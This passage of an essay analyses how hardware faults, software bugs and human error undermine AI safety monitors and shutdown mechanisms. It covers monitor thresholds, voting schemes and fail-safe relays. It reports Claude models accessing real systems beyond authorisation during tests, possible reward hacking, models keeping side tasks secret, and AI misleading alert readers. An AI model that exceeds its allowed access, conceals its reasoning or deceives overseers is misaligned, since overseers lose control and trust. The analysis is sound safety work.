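Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that the damage from a hardware error depends on where it occurs. When a model processes text, it calculates how strongly each word bears on the others, and errors in that calculation had lasting effects on training. Their protection method repeats this calculation and checks for abnormal values elsewhere. With it, training stayed close to an error-free run and took 1.65% to 6.76% longer. They tested it on two models with about a billion weights or fewer. If the added time stays that small for larger models, the expense of protection will not be why silent errors in training remain common.

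Making injected errors realistic is still a problem. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a simulation of faults in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU, which took three million hours of simulator time. The study recorded which bits went wrong and how errors clustered in results that the GPU computes together, so that others can inject more realistic errors. Ma and colleagues note that most earlier research looked at models in use rather than in training, and also commonly relied on injected faults.

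### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. According to the US investigators' preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

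The suspected cause was an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), one of two that help control the A320's pitch and roll. The airline's fault report, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026), named the second ELAC as the cause. A month after the flight, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. According to Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), its notice to airlines, the problem affected only one type of ELAC running software version L104. Earlier versions on that type were not vulnerable.

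Nobody has established the cause for certain. SIDC reports that Airbus tried many scenarios on a simulator containing real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except a particle strike. It adds that no burst of solar protons was under way that day, which makes a cosmic ray more likely than a solar particle. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July by the European regulator EASA, still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

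The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, reports that the dive probably began while control was passing from one ELAC to the other, and that the autopilot stayed on and corrected it after four or five seconds. This contained the failure, but too late to prevent the injuries. EASA warned that, in the worst case, such a movement could overload an aircraft's structure.

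Airbus told airlines to return to an earlier software version, L103+, before the next flight. Mechanics could load it onto both ELACs or swap the computers, which took about three hours of work. Airbus reported that around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change.

The repair removed what EASA calls a susceptibility that a software update had introduced, but it did not stop particles from hitting the computers. Daniels, who has worked on safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, suspects that the update added a function whose results no other channel checked, and that the software did not keep spare copies of critical data. He calls this a guess. When he worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team kept three copies of every critical value so that the software could detect and restore one that a particle had changed.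 If his guess about the A320 is right, a random event in one computer caused harm because of a systematic fault that every aircraft with the update shared.

### What a wrong bit does to a safety technique

Safety training changes an AI model's weights, so a hardware error that alters the weights could undo some of the training's effect. The effect of flipping one bit depends on its position in the number. In a common 32-bit format, some bits hold a weight's digits and others hold its exponent, which sets its scale. Flipping the last of the digit bits in a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.50000006, which would almost never matter. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably spoil the model's output badly enough for someone to notice.

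A more worrying error would leave the model fluent but less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Ma and colleagues showed that real hardware faults can change weights while the training loss looks normal, but they measured accuracy on ordinary questions, so any claim that such faults weaken safety training is an inference. A random error seems unlikely to damage only the safety training, although an attacker who could choose which bits to flip might manage it.

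The monitor's alert threshold is a single number, so one flipped bit can do much more damage there. Suppose the monitor gives every act a danger score from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 70 or above. In eight bits, 70 is 01000110. Flipping the first bit makes the threshold 198, and flipping the third makes it 102. No score can reach either number, so the monitor would keep running but never raise another alert. Flipping the second bit makes the threshold 6, and the person reading the alerts would soon notice the flood of them. The other five flips move the threshold by 16 points or less.

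This example is made up, but it resembles Meta's case of the missing files. The file-size check worked as intended, but the processor gave it a wrong number, so the software skipped files it should have unpacked. In the same way, a monitor that received a danger score of 0 from a faulty core would let a dangerous act through. Error-correcting memory would probably repair a flipped bit in the stored threshold, but not a score the processor had miscalculated.

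The relay that cuts the power stores no bits, but it can fail mechanically, for example if its contacts weld together, and the computer that controls it can send the wrong command. If engineers wire the relay to need a constant signal to keep the power on, a crashed computer or a broken wire shuts the AI system down. But a computer with a silent error might keep sending the signal when it should stop. These effects follow from how relays work, and the Google and Meta studies did not measure them.

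The company could catch many of these errors by regularly simulating a dangerous act and checking that the power goes off. This test would reveal a threshold of 198 or a welded contact, but it could easily miss a fault like the one in core 59, which appeared only with certain numbers.

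## Building a dependable system from undependable parts

Error-correcting memory uses a circuit that counts 1s to repair flipped bits, but that circuit can also fail. A second circuit could check the first, but then something would have to check the second. If every part of a machine can fail, including the parts that detect errors, it is not obvious that adding more parts can make the machine more dependable than its parts.

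Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed that a dependable system can be built from undependable parts, provided that the parts fail independently and rarely enough. The work began as five lectures at the California Institute of Technology and appeared in print in 1956. The result is the strongest theoretical reply to the argument about fallible bottlenecks, because it holds even when every part has an error rate that nobody can reduce.

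### Majority votes

Von Neumann's parts are gates. A gate takes a few signals, each 0 or 1, and outputs one signal. It outputs the wrong signal with probability e, regardless of its inputs and what the other gates do.

Mistakes accumulate when gates work one after another. Suppose each of 100 gates in a row passes on a 0 or a 1, and each independently flips it 1 time in 100. Two flips cancel out, so the final signal is wrong with probability ½(1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or about 43%. After 500 gates, it is wrong almost exactly half the time, so it carries almost no information about the input.

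A designer can reduce errors by building three copies of a circuit, feeding them the same inputs, and adding a majority gate that outputs whatever at least two copies agree on. Let x be the chance that a copy is wrong, and suppose the copies fail independently. All three are wrong with probability x³ and exactly two with probability 3x²(1 − x), so the majority is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. If x is 0.01, that is about 3 times in 10,000.

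But the majority gate also makes mistakes. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate errs. The total is

e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³).

The second term cannot be negative as long as the gate is right at least half the time, so the output is wrong with probability e or more, however good the copies are. If the copies and the gate all err 1 time in 100, the result is 0.0103, which is slightly worse than a single copy without any vote. Further rounds of copying and voting don't help, because the error settles where the formula returns the value it started from. That value is

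½(1 − √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))),

which is also about 0.0103 when e is 0.01.

A better final voter makes the system much more reliable. If three copies each fail with probability 0.01 and the voter fails with probability 0.001, the system fails with probability of about 0.0013, and the voter accounts for more than three quarters of that. Perfect copies would only reduce the total to 0.001, while a perfect voter would reduce it to 0.0003.

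In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Shannon (1958) compared the difficulty to the old question of "Who will watch the watchman". Von Neumann's first answer was to alternate, throughout the circuit, steps that compute with steps that correct errors by vote. This keeps the error at a fixed level instead of letting it grow, but that level cannot be lower than the error of the last gate. The number of gates also roughly triples with each step of the calculation. Von Neumann calculated that 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, which he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

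### Bundles of wires

The floor on the error rate exists because the machine's answer leaves on one wire, which comes from one gate. Von Neumann's second method sends every signal along a bundle of thousands of wires. The bundle stands for 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and for 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a failure.

To combine two bundles, the machine pairs each wire in one with a wire in the other and gives every pair its own gate. If 2% of the wires in each bundle are wrong, about 4% of the outputs may be wrong, and the gates add errors of their own. A restoring stage then reduces these errors by shuffling the wires and taking majority votes among groups of three, with a separate gate for every output wire. If those gates err 1 time in 200, a bundle with 4.5% of its wires wrong comes out with about 1.1% wrong.

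The shuffle is necessary because wires split from the same earlier wire all carry its errors. Three such wires would always agree, so a vote among them would correct nothing.

Even after many restoring stages, about 0.5% of the wires are wrong, because the latest gates introduce new errors and no wire is more dependable than the gate that feeds it. But a bundle fails only if more than 7% of its wires are wrong at once. That rarely happens in a large bundle, just as 1,000 coin tosses are far less likely than 10 to come up 70% heads.

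Von Neumann estimated the chance of failure for a version of the method built from two-input gates that err 1 time in 200. Michael Godfrey, who prepared an edition of the lectures in 2010, found a mistake in one formula and recalculated the figures:

| Wires in each bundle | Chance that one operation fails |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 100 |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 9 in 10 billion billion |

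For large bundles, every 1,200 or so extra wires make failure about ten times less likely. In this model, adding enough wires can reduce the probability of failure below any level above zero, even though every gate still errs 1 time in 200.

### How much error the gates may have

Neither method works if the gates are too unreliable. Von Neumann's calculation for bundles of two-input gates requires an error rate below about 1.07%. Above that, the risk of failure stays above a fixed level however many wires the bundles have. His first method provably works at error rates below 0.73%, but he noticed that no version of it could work at error rates of 1/6 or above.

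The figure of 1/6 comes from what a vote does to a signal that is nearly lost. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability ½ − d, where d is its small advantage over a coin toss. Putting this into the formula for the vote gives an output that is wrong with probability

½ − (1 − 2e)(1.5d − 2d³).

When d is small, the vote multiplies the advantage by about 1.5(1 − 2e), which is greater than 1 only if e is less than 1/6. With noisier gates, each vote shrinks the advantage. For example, if the gates err 1 time in 5 and the copies start out wrong 10% of the time, the first vote raises the error to about 22%, the second to 27% and the third to 31%.

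Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that a cleverer circuit can't succeed where majority votes fail if it is a "formula", a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. At an error rate of 1/6 or more, no formula of three-input gates can reliably compute every function. Below 1/6, every function has a formula that computes it reliably, but the proof requires gates that are "reliably unreliable", meaning that each errs with exactly the stated probability. If gates may err less often than stated, by an unknown amount, the limit is somewhere between about 0.084 and 1/6.

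Gates with more inputs can tolerate more error, since they take a vote among more copies. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) gives the exact limit for formulas whose gates have any odd number of inputs, which is about 23% for five inputs. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) gives the limit for two-input gates as (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%.

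General circuits, in which one gate can feed several others, are harder to analyse. An earlier bound by Evans and Schulman rules out reliable computation with three-input gates whose error rate is about 21% or more, so the limit for these circuits lies between 1/6 (about 17%) and about 21%.

These theorems use a weak sense of "reliable". Evans and Schulman require only that the probability of a correct output exceed 1/2 by some fixed amount on every input, so a circuit that is right 51% of the time could qualify. They also note that the gate producing the output always errs with probability e. An error rate below 1/6 therefore makes computation possible, but an arbitrarily dependable output requires the bundles instead of a single wire.

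### What the extra gates cost

Each gate in the original design becomes about three gates per wire in the bundle, so with 20,000 wires in each bundle the machine needs about 60,000 times as many gates. Shannon gives this figure for reducing an error rate of 1 in 200 to 1 in 10²⁰, though the recalculated table suggests something closer to 1 in 10¹⁸.

Von Neumann applied the method to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every 5 microseconds. For the machine to make only one error every eight hours, each bundle would need about 14,000 wires, or roughly 100 million tubes in total. He called this impractical with the technology of his time. But a quarter more wires would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable. Each further nine of reliability adds the same number of wires, whereas in the earlier example each one doubled the company's costs.

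The redundancy needed per gate also grows slowly with the size of the machine. *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1986) reports that a circuit of L reliable gates can be rebuilt from a number of unreliable gates proportional to L log L. Von Neumann had argued for this informally, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov proved it. They also found functions for which this growth rate can't be improved, but Pippenger showed that a constant multiple of L is enough for almost all functions. Even at the L log L rate, a machine with a billion gates needs only one and a half times as much redundancy per gate as a machine with a million.

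Correcting errors takes extra time as well as extra gates. Pippenger describes a scheme in which gates that err up to 1.6% of the time can compute any function in about twice as many steps as perfect gates, with the right answer at least 95.6% of the time. *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits* (Krishna and Zémor, 2025) gives evidence that circuits must trade off speed, redundancy and error tolerance. For a broad class of error-correcting codes, a circuit that computes on encoded data in short steps cannot tolerate a growing number of errors without also using a growing share of redundant bits.

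Transistors err so much less often than 1 time in 200 that ordinary computers don't need bundles of this size, but quantum computers do need heavy redundancy. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (2026) describes the same apparent paradox, in which the circuits that correct errors are made of noisy gates. A similar "threshold theorem" resolves it by showing that arbitrarily long computations can run with arbitrarily few errors if each component's error rate is below a fixed value. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) explains that one way to do this is to treat the error-corrected circuit as an ordinary circuit and correct it again by the same method. As Krishna and Zémor note, classical computers do the decoding, so part of the work moves to a machine far more dependable than the quantum gates.

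### What this does to the argument about bottlenecks

In von Neumann's model, every gate has a failure probability of at least 1 in 200, and the machine depends on gates throughout. Each gate therefore satisfies the argument's third premise, that nobody can push a part's failure probability below some floor. But the machine's failure probability can still be made arbitrarily low, so a minimum failure probability for every part does not imply a minimum for the whole machine.

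The fourth premise, that a technique is never more reliable than a part it depends on, still holds for a technique that ends in a single part. Von Neumann says nearly the same about the last gate of a single-wire machine. If a company's technique ends in one switch or one person, the bundle method does not make that switch or person more reliable.

A bundle also has to act on the world without first passing through a single gate. A muscle works this way. Each nerve fibre activates its own muscle fibres, so the pull hardly weakens if a few nerve fibres fail to fire. A data centre could work the same way if every rack of computers had its own monitor and relay. If 1% of the relays stuck, 1% of the racks would stay on. Whether that counted as a successful shutdown would depend on what the AI system could do with those racks.

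Making a bundle out of people is harder still. A majority vote helps only if each voter is right more often than not. Three independent readers who each mishandle 1 alert in 100 would reach a wrong majority about 3 times in 10,000. But if an AI system writes messages that mislead each reader 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong almost 65% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse. Allowing any single reader to cut the power would work better. If their errors were independent, ten such readers would all miss the same act only 0.6% of the time. However, readers who see the same misleading message are unlikely to make independent errors.

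The theorem does not cover systematic faults, because copies of a faulty design will agree on the same wrong answer.

### Dealing with the last element

Engineers seldom need thousands of wires, because they can choose a simple part for the end of the chain. A majority voter with three inputs has only eight possible combinations of inputs, so a technician can test them all in a few minutes and repeat the test every month. It is therefore reasonable to expect a voter to fail at a rate of 0.001 when the copies fail at 0.01. Nobody could test every possible input to a monitor that reads whatever an AI system writes.

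A company can also duplicate the last element physically. With two switches in series on the same supply line, opening either one cuts the power. If each sticks closed 1 time in 10,000 and they fail independently, both stick 1 time in 100 million. No separate device has to compare them, because current flows only when both are closed. The switches have to be downstream of any batteries and generators, which would otherwise keep the computers running after the main supply was cut.

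Engineers designing a fail-safe system assume that parts will break and arrange for the most likely failures to leave the system in a harmless state. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnetic latches hold control rods above the core. If the latches lose power because a supply fails or a cable is cut, the rods drop under their own weight and stop the chain reaction within seconds.

Railway signals use the same principle. A weak current runs through the rails of a section of track and holds a relay closed, which allows the signal to show green. When a train enters the section, its wheels divert the current, the relay opens and the signal turns red. A flat battery or a broken wire has the same effect, so these faults delay trains but do not cause collisions.

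A fail-safe relay is designed to cut the power when it fails, though it may fail as often as an ordinary relay. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a relay has already failed when someone needs it, and 99% of these failures leave the circuit open. The chance that the power stays on when it should go off is then only 1 in 100,000. The other failures cut the power when it should have stayed on.

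The company could treat the person at the alert desk in a similar way. The AI system's permission to run could expire every ten minutes unless the person renewed it, so the system would stop if the person collapsed. But a fail-safe responds only to silence, so it would not catch a wrong answer that looks right, such as a renewal from a person the AI system has deceived.

### Voting on a shutdown

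Protective systems often have several channels, each with its own sensor and its own decision, and a rule for how many have to agree before the system stops. Suppose the company has monitors that each miss 1% of dangerous acts. Each also calls for a shutdown on 2% of the harmless acts that look suspicious enough for it to examine. If the monitors err independently, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Dangerous acts missed | Harmless acts that cause a shutdown |
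|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1% | 2% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |

With two monitors, the company has to choose which error to reduce. If either monitor can stop the AI system, misses become a hundred times rarer than with one monitor, but false shutdowns nearly double. If both have to agree, false shutdowns become fifty times rarer, but misses nearly double. With a third monitor, the company can reduce both errors by requiring any two of the three to agree, which makes misses about 34 times rarer and false shutdowns about 17 times rarer than with one monitor. A technician can also take one monitor out for repair while the other two continue under whichever two-monitor rule the company prefers.

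Engineers can build two-of-three voting into the wiring, which avoids the need for a separate voter that would bring back the problem of the last gate. They split the supply line into three parallel branches and put two contacts in each, for monitors A and B, B and C, and C and A. A monitor that detects danger opens both of its contacts. If only A does so, current still flows through the branch for B and C. If any two monitors do so, every branch is broken and the power goes off.

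A stuck contact can keep the power on only if a monitor also misses the act or the other contact in the same branch also sticks. If each contact independently sticks 1 time in 10,000, the chance of a missed shutdown rises from 0.000298 to about 0.000304. A single switch with the same fault rate at the end of the line would raise it to about 0.0004. For one decision, the wiring tolerates faults in its own parts, as von Neumann's bundles do for a whole computer, but it uses six contacts instead of thousands of gates.

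The choice between "either of two" and "two of three" depends on how bad each error is. Suppose the monitors examine 10,000 acts, of which 10 are dangerous. The first rule lets through an expected 0.001 dangerous acts and causes about 396 false shutdowns. The second lets through about 0.003 and causes about 12. The first rule is better only if one missed act is worse than roughly 190,000 false shutdowns. Someone who believes, as Cappelen and colleagues do, that the harm from AI may have no upper limit could prefer the first rule. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that staff who face hundreds of needless shutdowns might start to bypass the monitors.

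### Where the calculations stop applying

All these figures assume that parts fail independently. Von Neumann called it unrealistic to give every component one constant error rate. He expected real components to fail more often on some inputs than on others and to change with age and surroundings. Monitors trained on the same examples may also share blind spots, and no voting rule can catch an act that they all miss.

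Physical copies can also fail together. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983, an automatic system sent a signal to shut down the reactor, but the two circuit breakers that should have released the control rods both failed to open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. A power failure would also have made the rods drop, but the power stayed on.

Some of the theorems don't require errors to be fully independent. *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács, 1986) requires only that any particular set of n errors occur together with probability at most pⁿ, for some small p. If p is 0.01, the probability that three given parts all fail at once must be at most 1 in a million. A shared cause that disables all three 1 time in 5,000 breaks this condition.

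A system can sometimes tolerate errors even when an opponent chooses where they fall. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* reports that thresholds exist for some kinds of deliberately chosen errors, as long as the opponent is limited in where or how strongly it can interfere. The proven thresholds are generally lower than those researchers observe for random noise. For an AI safeguard, this would mean keeping most of the monitors out of the AI system's reach, not just having many of them.

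The plan that connects the parts must also be right. According to Gács, von Neumann had to assume that the intricate wiring of his circuits was immune to errors. That wiring would not fit into three-dimensional space with wires of constant length, and longer wires are more likely to fail. Gács designed a row of simple machines that communicate only with their neighbours. They store the error-correction scheme as data and repair that data as they run. His proof covers temporary errors but not machines that break permanently. Someone still has to give all the machines the right rule to follow.

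A wrong connection can defeat even a fail-safe design. In 1988, a technician rewiring signals near Clapham Junction in London left an old wire in place. It touched its former terminal and fed current to a relay that should have opened. The relay itself worked correctly, but the current kept it closed, so the signal failed to turn red behind a train, and 35 people died in the collision that followed.

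Finally, fail-safe design needs a harmless state to fail into, and some systems don't have one. A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of its full power. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as intended when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted. An aircraft's flight controls can't be switched off in flight, so on the A320 a second computer has to take over when the first fails.

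An AI system that runs a hospital's ventilators likewise needs a backup that can take over when the switch opens. That backup has to work when needed, and cutting its power would not make it safe.

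## Errors in the code and settings that people write

A vote among a thousand copies of the company's monitor can still work if hundreds of them crash. But if a programmer typed "less than" where the code needed "greater than", every copy will miss the same dangerous act, and voting won't correct the mistake. A monitor that another team wrote separately might not contain that mistake, though it could contain others.

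Once the programmer has fixed the comparison, an update removes the fault from all thousand machines as easily as the mistake reached them. Unlike a relay, the corrected line will never wear out.

### What a failure probability means for a program

A program that always fails on the same inputs still has a failure probability, because the inputs arrive by chance. If an input from real use has probability p of triggering a fault, the program fails with probability p per use. If n copies receive the same input, they all fail together with probability p, whereas n parts that failed independently would all fail with probability pⁿ.

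Suppose two companies use the monitor that crashes on messages longer than a million characters. At the first company, 1 message in 10 million is that long. The second company sends whole databases as messages, so 1 in 1,000 of its messages is that long. The same monitor is therefore ten thousand times more likely to crash on any given message at the second company.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) objects to applying hardware failure statistics to software, because software failures are systematic and only a change to the design or its documentation can remove their cause. One example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Because the fault depends partly on timing, the program can work on one run and fail on the next with the same input, which makes a systematic failure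 look random.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a program like a relay with a known rate of wear. It leaves p meaningful but means that someone has to estimate it again whenever the code or its use changes. A programmer could not work out which line to fix from p alone, even if p were accurate.

### How often people make mistakes

Many estimates of human error go back to a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 1983. They estimated that a person ticking off each step of a long checklist will skip a given step about 3 times in 1,000, compared with about 1 time in 100 for a person who doesn't tick off the steps. Someone who checks another person's routine work will miss an error about 1 time in 10. These numbers rest largely on expert judgement, so they are only a rough guide.

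In a 1999 experiment, Raymond Panko had 60 students search a spreadsheet for eight errors he had planted. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. If group members had missed errors independently, the groups would have found about 95%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. They found fewer, evidently because some errors were hard for everyone to see.

Programmers usually measure errors in code as defects per thousand lines. In 1996 the journalist Charles Fishman described the team that wrote the space shuttle's flight software. The last 11 versions of that software, each about 420,000 lines long, had 17 errors in total, or about 0.004 per thousand lines. Fishman's figure for a commercial program of similar complexity was 5,000 errors, or about 12 per thousand lines. The comparison is rough, but the commercial rate is about 3,000 times higher. The shuttle team spent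 around $35 million a year to achieve its lower rate.

The argument about bottlenecks depends on the error rate having a minimum above zero. The shuttle figures show that ordinary programming has an error rate far above any such minimum, and that even an expensive and careful team made mistakes.

Counting a program's faults doesn't show how often it will fail. In a 1984 study of IBM software, Edward Adams found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with a hundred such faults would fail about once in 50 years, but a program with one easily triggered fault might fail every day.

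### A reversed sign at OpenAI

In 2019, a coding error at OpenAI made a training method do the opposite of what was intended. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe the error in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way.

People known as labelers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. A second model, the reward model, learnt to predict their choices and gave each continuation a score, r. Training then adjusted GPT-2 to increase

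R = r − β × drift,

where "drift" measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, a model can earn high scores with nonsense. One that the researchers trained without it produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

Then someone refactored the code, which means reorganising it without intending to change what it does. The change reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole formula would have given −r + β × drift, which rewards strange text, and the researchers would have got gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The paper does not print the faulty code, but its description fits two reversals that cancelled out in the second term:

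R = −r − β × drift.

The model therefore kept writing natural English, but training pushed it toward the continuations that people would like least. With the correct formula, the ideal model multiplies each text's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Suppose two continuations start out equally likely, with scores of 2 and −2, and β is 1. Correct training makes the better one about 55 times as likely as the worse one, while reversing the signs makes the worse one about 55 times as likely as the better one.

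OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a training run in which the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was. The labelers were instructed to treat such text as strongly negative. They could see what the model was writing but had no way to stop the training. The researchers were asleep while it ran and discovered the problem only after it finished. OpenAI called the result "maximally bad output" and suggested that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, could have prevented it.

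A backup computer would have run the same reversed formula. Checking that a cheerful sentence earned a higher reward than a gloomy one would probably have caught the error. That test takes seconds to run, but somebody has to think of it beforehand.

The same project also had an error that no test of the code would have revealed. For a second task, summarising text, the labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. OpenAI's researchers thought the human summaries were better, and suspected that labelers in a hurry were choosing whatever looked copied.

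Labelers also disagreed with each other. On the happy-text task, two labelers chose the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time. Two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time, and random choices would agree 25% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in taste, but a reward model trained on such choices learns the labelers' carelessness as well as their preferences.

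Coding errors can also mislead people about whether a safety problem exists. A paper presented in 2025 reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training OpenAI had used on GPT-2, can unintentionally teach models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* is a review of that paper's code. In an experiment with questions about stories, the code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. Those examples could teach a model to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. When the reviewers fixed the bugs in that experiment, training appeared to make the model much more accurate instead of more misleading. They did not rerun the other experiments, and they agree that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

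### Reasoning that the grader was not meant to see

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. During training, a grading program scores the model's work. If the grader can also read the reasoning, training may favour reasoning that looks good, making it a worse guide to what the model is doing. Developers who want to rely on the reasoning therefore try to hide it from the grader.

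Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had given the grading code access to the reasoning of the model Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and some science and mathematics. The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had gone uncorrected.

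Anthropic does not know how much the training error changed the model, but considers it plausible that the error affected how well the model can keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a side task without revealing it. Among attempts with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Nobody has shown that the training error caused the rise, and Mythos Preview was also more capable in general.

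Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists an earlier error of this kind, which exposed the reasoning in fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4, from 2025, also had its reasoning exposed. The cause there seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid the exposure at all, so correct code would not have helped.

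Redwood Research thinks that an inspector who looked at 100 random samples of what the grader received would probably have caught the larger error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance that 100 random episodes include no affected ones is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,200. But if an error affected 1 episode in 10,000, an inspector who looked at 100 samples would miss it 99% of the time, and would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding it.

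A better check for rare errors is to change only the reasoning in a transcript and see whether the grade changes. A computer can repeat this across many tasks. Redwood Research guesses that setting up a process to catch most faulty tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks, though it calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. It also notes that Anthropic did not rely heavily on readable reasoning in its case for the model's safety, and may have been more careful with what it did rely on.

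In its own assessment, Anthropic also found mistakes in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that they posed no significant risk with this model, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable ones. Anthropic screens training tasks for "reward hacks", which are ways to earn a high score without doing the job. The screening caught many faulty tasks but missed others, and Anthropic has not measured what share it catches. Errors in building the tasks may have contributed to some of the reckless behaviour that employees later saw when they used the model.

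### Tests with an open internet connection

A setting can be wrong even when the code is right. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

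The instructions also did not state which systems the model was allowed to attack. In four runs of one test, the model went after the same real target. Repeating the test gave no protection because each run had the same open connection and the same incomplete instructions.

People also made mistakes when they investigated. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model might have had internet access, and reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed and discovered a fourth incident, from January. A much wider search then found no other case as serious.

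The company had also described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided that its claims about the models' beliefs had been too strong. It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness that were more severe than its tests before release had revealed. Those tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

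Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. That makes the network setting a fallible bottleneck, but one that is fairly easy to check. Before each test, a program could try to reach an outside address and block the test if it succeeded. This check would not depend on what anyone believed about how the partner had configured the network.

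### When AI writes the code

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne count the programmers who write safety code as a bottleneck. That description is becoming out of date. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software in May 2026. This figure is Anthropic's own measurement and covers its code in general, not safety code specifically.

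AI models also make mistakes when they write code. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks, each of which could be solved with or without a known type of security flaw. The models introduced a flaw in 45% of cases. Those models are now old, and the test did not include human programmers, so it does not show that people would have done better. But a model's mistakes can spread further than a person's, because if thousands of companies use the same model, a mistake it tends to make can end up in all their programs, including ones that were supposed to check each other.

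People remain responsible for deciding what the code should do and whether to accept it, and they have more code to review as AI systems write more. The number of faulty changes that go into use each week is the number of changes made, times the share that contain a fault, times the share of faults that reviewers miss. If a company makes 100 changes a week, 1 in 10 is faulty, and reviewers miss 37% of the faults, as Panko's students did, then about 4 faulty changes go into use each week.

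Now suppose an AI system writes 500 changes a week with half the fault rate. If the same reviewers have a fifth of the time for each change and miss 60% of the faults, 15 faulty changes get through. The code is better on average, but the company is adding faults four times as fast. These numbers are made up, and the result depends most on the share of faults that rushed reviewers miss.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with safety documents. Pressure to move faster reduces scrutiny, and AI-generated documents can look coherent without any person understanding them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the past, a good safety case was evidence that its writers understood the system, but it is weaker evidence of human understanding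 if an AI wrote it.

Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers should have to show that they can explain the argument, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI system to write its product code, and found that working out what people needed to understand led to changes in the system's design. They have not yet given the resulting tests to anyone, so it is unclear whether the tests would detect a manager who only seems to understand.

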